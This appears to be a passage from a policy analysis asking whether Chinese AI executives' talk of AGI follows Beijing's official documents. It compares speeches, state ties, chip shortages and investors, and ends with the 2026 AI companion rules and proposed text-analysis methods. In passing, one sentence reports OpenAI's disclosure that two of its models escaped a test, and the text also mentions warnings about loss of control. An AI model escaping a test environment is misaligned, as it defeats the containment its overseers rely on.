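| April 2023: Politburo tells officials to take general AI seriously | 11 April: Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund announces a large model | May 2023: Liang names AGI as his aim | Plans came first | Heide, Yu Lili |
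| March 2024: premier announces AI+ | May 2023: Liang on AGI | July 2024: Liang says AGI is the destination | None | ChinaTalk |
| August 2025: AI+ plan omits general AI | March 2024: Liu Qingfeng wants AGI included in AI+ | September 2025: Eddie Wu predicts AGI, then superintelligence | Stronger | State Council, Geopolitechs |
| March 2026: Five-Year Plan says "explore" general AI | January 2026: Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin speak at an AGI summit | May 2026: Liang puts AGI first | None | Concordia AI, ChinaTalk |
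| July 2026: Xi warns about loss of control | May 2026: Liang mentions no dangers | November 2026: Tang warns about human oversight | One leader, four months later | ChinaTalk, Levi Li |

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced its large model before the Politburo meeting that mentioned general AI. Liang's interview of May 2023 could look like a response to the Politburo because it came less than a month after that meeting.

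If leaders were taking their goals from the AI+ plan, they should have talked less about AGI after its release. But the head of Alibaba gave his speech on superintelligence a month later. The Five-Year Plan then included an official phrase about general AI that leaders could quote, but there is little sign that they did.

Executives' vocabulary does follow policy documents. Wu quoted the AI+ plan within three months of its release, and Lei Jun of Xiaomi put "AI+" at the head of his legislative proposals. Some of this match is automatic, since executives can't repeat an official phrase before officials coin it. A stricter test would be whether executives drop an old phrase when officials do.

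Five events are too few to separate the effect of policy from the effect of other news. Tang's warning, for example, followed Xi's speech, but it also followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test.

### Do leaders speak differently at official events?

| Company | More official setting | Less official setting | Same speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | November 2025, Wuzhen: superintelligence is far off | September 2025, Hangzhou: the path to it is becoming clearer | Yes |
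| Moonshot | January 2026, Davos panel on AI+: adoption | January 2026, AGI summit in Beijing: a defence of AGI | No |
| Xiaomi | March 2026, legislature: robots in factories | March 2026, technology forum in Beijing: self-improving AI | No |
| DeepSeek | January 2025, premier's symposium: remarks not public | July 2024, interview: AGI is the destination | Yes |

Alibaba is the only company for which we have the texts of two speeches by the same person on the same subject. Wu's speeches support the prediction, though his audiences differed in other ways too. Many of his listeners in Hangzhou were customers who might rent more of Alibaba's computers if they believed him.

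DeepSeek could have provided a better test than Moonshot or Xiaomi, where the comparisons involve different people with different jobs. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) reports that Liang spoke on 20 January 2025 at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on his draft work report. If a text of Liang's remarks existed, readers could compare it with what he had told a journalist six months earlier.

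### Do companies closer to the state sound more like it?

| Company | Tie to the state | What its leader said about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | State-owned China Mobile is a main shareholder | March 2024: AI+ should include it |
| Zhipu | Local-government funds and state customers | July 2026: running at full speed towards it |
| DeepSeek | No state investment until June 2026 | 2023, 2024 and May 2026: it is the goal |
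| Alibaba | Privately controlled, listed | September 2025: it is inevitable |
| Tencent | Privately controlled, listed | January 2026: many models matter more than one big system |

The leaders of iFlytek and Zhipu have both endorsed AGI, despite their companies' close ties to the state. Alibaba and Tencent are in similar positions, yet their executives talk about AGI quite differently. State ties can't explain that difference, though they may explain why Liu, at iFlytek, uses so much official vocabulary.

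DeepSeek is more informative because its relationship with the state changed while its founder stayed the same. According to Singer and Sheehan, by mid-2025 authorities in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. In May 2026, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* reported that a state-backed chip fund was due to help lead DeepSeek's financing, and that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation.

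Liang did not tone down his goal when state money was on offer. He didn't have to, because the state fund that eventually took part supplied only about 2% of the round. A founder who needed the state for half his funding might have been more careful. Five companies are too few to show whether policy causes leaders to speak this way, especially since the companies also sell different things.

### What explains the statements better?

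Founders' beliefs and the example of American labs best explain why these leaders chose AGI as a goal. What these leaders say about reaching it depends more on chips, customers and investors.

#### Scarce chips

Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI. His shortage of computing power explains that estimate better than policy does, because policy gives executives no reason to be so pessimistic about a national priority.

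The chip shortage may also shape what leaders hope to achieve. According to ChinaTalk, Liang expected in the leaked investor meeting that China would become the world's "token factory", making AI cheaper as it had made manufactured goods cheaper. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and developers charge for.) Competing on price makes sense for a company that can't get enough chips to train the largest models.

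#### Business customers

Dowson Tong of Tencent played down AGI at Davos, which his cloud customers explain better than the AI+ plan does.

But policy helps create those customers. After DeepSeek released R1, state-owned companies and local governments hurried to install its models, partly to show they were carrying out the leadership's priorities. An executive who talks about applications because customers want them may therefore be following policy indirectly.

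The need to attract customers does not explain what Liang says about AGI. He has little interest in products, even though businesses are DeepSeek's largest source of income and he gave investors a hypothetical income figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year. At one point in 2025 DeepSeek considered closing its consumer services, and ChinaTalk reports that he thinks products will be trivial to build once general intelligence exists.

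#### Investors

Wu forecast that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would survive. Investors' demands explain this forecast better than the AI+ plan does, since Alibaba's shareholders would like to hear that few rivals will be left. Investors' demands also explain why Liang, who cares so little about products, said DeepSeek might soon make a net profit and then list its shares.

They don't explain his goal of AGI, which he had before he took any outside money.

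#### Founders' beliefs

In May 2023 Liang explained his move from finance to AI by saying that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next". The AI+ plan came later, so the most likely remaining explanation is that he believed what he said, though outsiders can only infer this.

Scientists' interest in the subject also predates the policy. Huang Tiejun wrote about a "superbrain" two years before the 2017 plan. Zhou Bowen, who heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, according to Logogram.

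It is harder to separate belief from self-interest at a listed company such as Alibaba.

#### American labs

American developers probably influenced Wu's choice of the word "superintelligence" more than Beijing did. American labs use the word constantly, and none of the three national plans has a term for the concept. Chinese company leaders may also say so little about danger because they are following American labs and expect them to solve the safety problem. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on security and alignment.

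American progress also changes what Chinese companies do. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in The Information that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising outside money. If so, Liang was explaining his plans to investors because of an American model.

### Can scientists and founders change what Beijing says?

Official phrases sometimes start with experts. In 2021, an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms asking people to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Its chair was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who also advises the State Council (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Xi used the same words in July 2026, at least in English translation. Five years is a long gap and the phrase is an obvious one, so the match is only suggestive.

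Another phrase went the opposite way, from Xi to a set of AI principles. In October 2018, Xi asked for "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI. In 2019, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work on principles saying that AI should be safe and controllable.

Xue, Fu, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi are the best-known people behind CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute. They have unusually good access to officials and have warned about severe risks for years. Yao said at WAIC in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that they would be eliminated if they did nothing.

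The group launched CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025 with a call for early-warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity. Two months later, Xi asked the Politburo for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced him, and that the leadership backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. In mid-2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no budget or research staff of its own, and its website was only in English.

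The institute's founders also adapted to the state. In their launch document, they call for AI that is "safe, controllable, and reliable", which is the official phrase in a different order. "Safety" comes before "development" in the institute's English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues suggest that the two names were meant to appeal to both foreign and domestic audiences.

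Scientists disagree about how to approach AI. Huang co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021 and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger defenses rather than weaken the technology. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of Chinese academics, scientists and journalists who think AI is overhyped or worry about wasteful deployment and lost jobs. Leaders can choose the experts who support what they already want to do.

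Founders have access to policymakers too, as Liang's invitation to the premier's meeting shows. Without a text of what he said there, nobody can check whether any of it reached the final work report.

### How companies fared over AI companions

Companies' influence is easier to see when a rule would cost them money. Draft rules on humanlike AI from December 2025, which covered companion apps, required companies to get a user's separate consent before training models on that user's chats. Existing standards let companies use chats by default, as long as users could reach the off switch within four clicks.

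China's draft rules on AI companions "caused heated discussion" in the industry, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, expected AI companies to object collectively, in a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Singer and Sheehan (2026) noted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that almost all the companies train on users' chats, and expected officials to soften or remove the clause on this practice.

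Officials issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. The comparison below uses AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) and a summary of the final text by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
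| Services covered | Humanlike AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only continuous emotional interaction, with work, teaching and customer-service tools exempt |
| User threatening self-harm | A person must take over the chat | The company must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training data | Must reflect core socialist values | Requirement kept |
| Minors | A guardian must permit companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives at all |

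Officials made concessions on costs but not on ideology, and they became stricter about children. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, had predicted that they would weaken the clause on socialist values because it would be so hard to enforce, but they kept it.

It is less clear that the companies' objections caused the changes. No company appears to have objected publicly under its own name. Legal scholars had also criticised the draft. One of them, Jeremy Daum, warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could worsen a user's distress. Regulators also had their own reasons not to hold back an industry that Beijing wants to grow.

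The 2023 rules on generative AI are a better-documented case. The draft required developers to ensure their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. After scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly, the final version required only "effective measures" to improve the data.

Official wording can help companies in these arguments. The AI+ plan calls for faster development of "companion-type" applications, as Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in a Sun Yat-sen University journal. A company could therefore tell the regulator that a harsh rule on companion applications would obstruct the State Council's own plan.

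Both disputes suggest that Chinese companies object when a policy hurts them. There is no comparable record of them asking Beijing to change how it talks about AGI, apart from a few proposals such as Liu's in 2024. The official wording probably does them too little harm for them to contest it.

### Has anyone measured this?

No published study appears to count AGI terms across Chinese policy texts, company filings or speeches. Several studies measure how Chinese companies repeat policy language in general, mostly in annual reports.

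*Firms' Rhetorical Nationalism* analysed more than 41,000 annual reports that listed companies published between 2000 and 2020. The researchers used machine learning to build lists of words for national pride, hostility to foreigners, national revival and the company's role in that revival. They measured the share of these words in each report, giving some words more weight than others, and found that nationalist language had increased.

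Mueller's *The Party and the Firm* measured how closely companies' language matches the Party's. The match was common but not universal, grew over time, and was stronger in state-owned companies and strategic sectors. Companies also moved closer to the Party's language after regulators inspected them. These findings are better evidence that fear of the state and dependence on it affect how Chinese companies talk than five AI companies can provide.

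Other studies also suggest that companies gain from such language. Zhou, Pan and Wu (2024), in *Effect of innovation disclosure in annual reports on R&D subsidies in China*, found that companies were more likely to receive research subsidies if their reports said a lot about innovation. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies can't explain the result. *Policy perception of Chinese private firms and corporate investment efficiency* used text similarity to score how well private companies' statements about the future reflected policy. Companies with high scores tended to invest more efficiently afterwards, which suggests that some of them were using policy as information and not just flattering officials.

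Annual reports are cautious legal documents, and leaders mostly talk about AGI in speeches and interviews. The closest work on AGI itself, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, maps scientific papers and the institutions that produced them, not what executives say.

A useful dataset would cover perhaps fifteen companies from 2021 onwards. It would include every speech, interview, earnings call and filing in the original Chinese, even those that never mention AGI, so that researchers could calculate how often leaders bring it up. For each text, researchers would record the speaker, the host, the audience and how much the company relied on state money at the time. They would have to read each use of 通用人工智能 in context, because the term has two meanings, and count mentions of superintelligence and "self-evolution" separately.

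Researchers would also need the same data for American lab leaders. If both groups began to talk more about AGI in the same month, a new model would be a more likely cause than a document from Beijing. Comparing what the same person says at official and unofficial events would probably reveal more than comparing speeches before and after a document, because Beijing issues a major text on AI only once or twice a year, while some executives speak in public every month.
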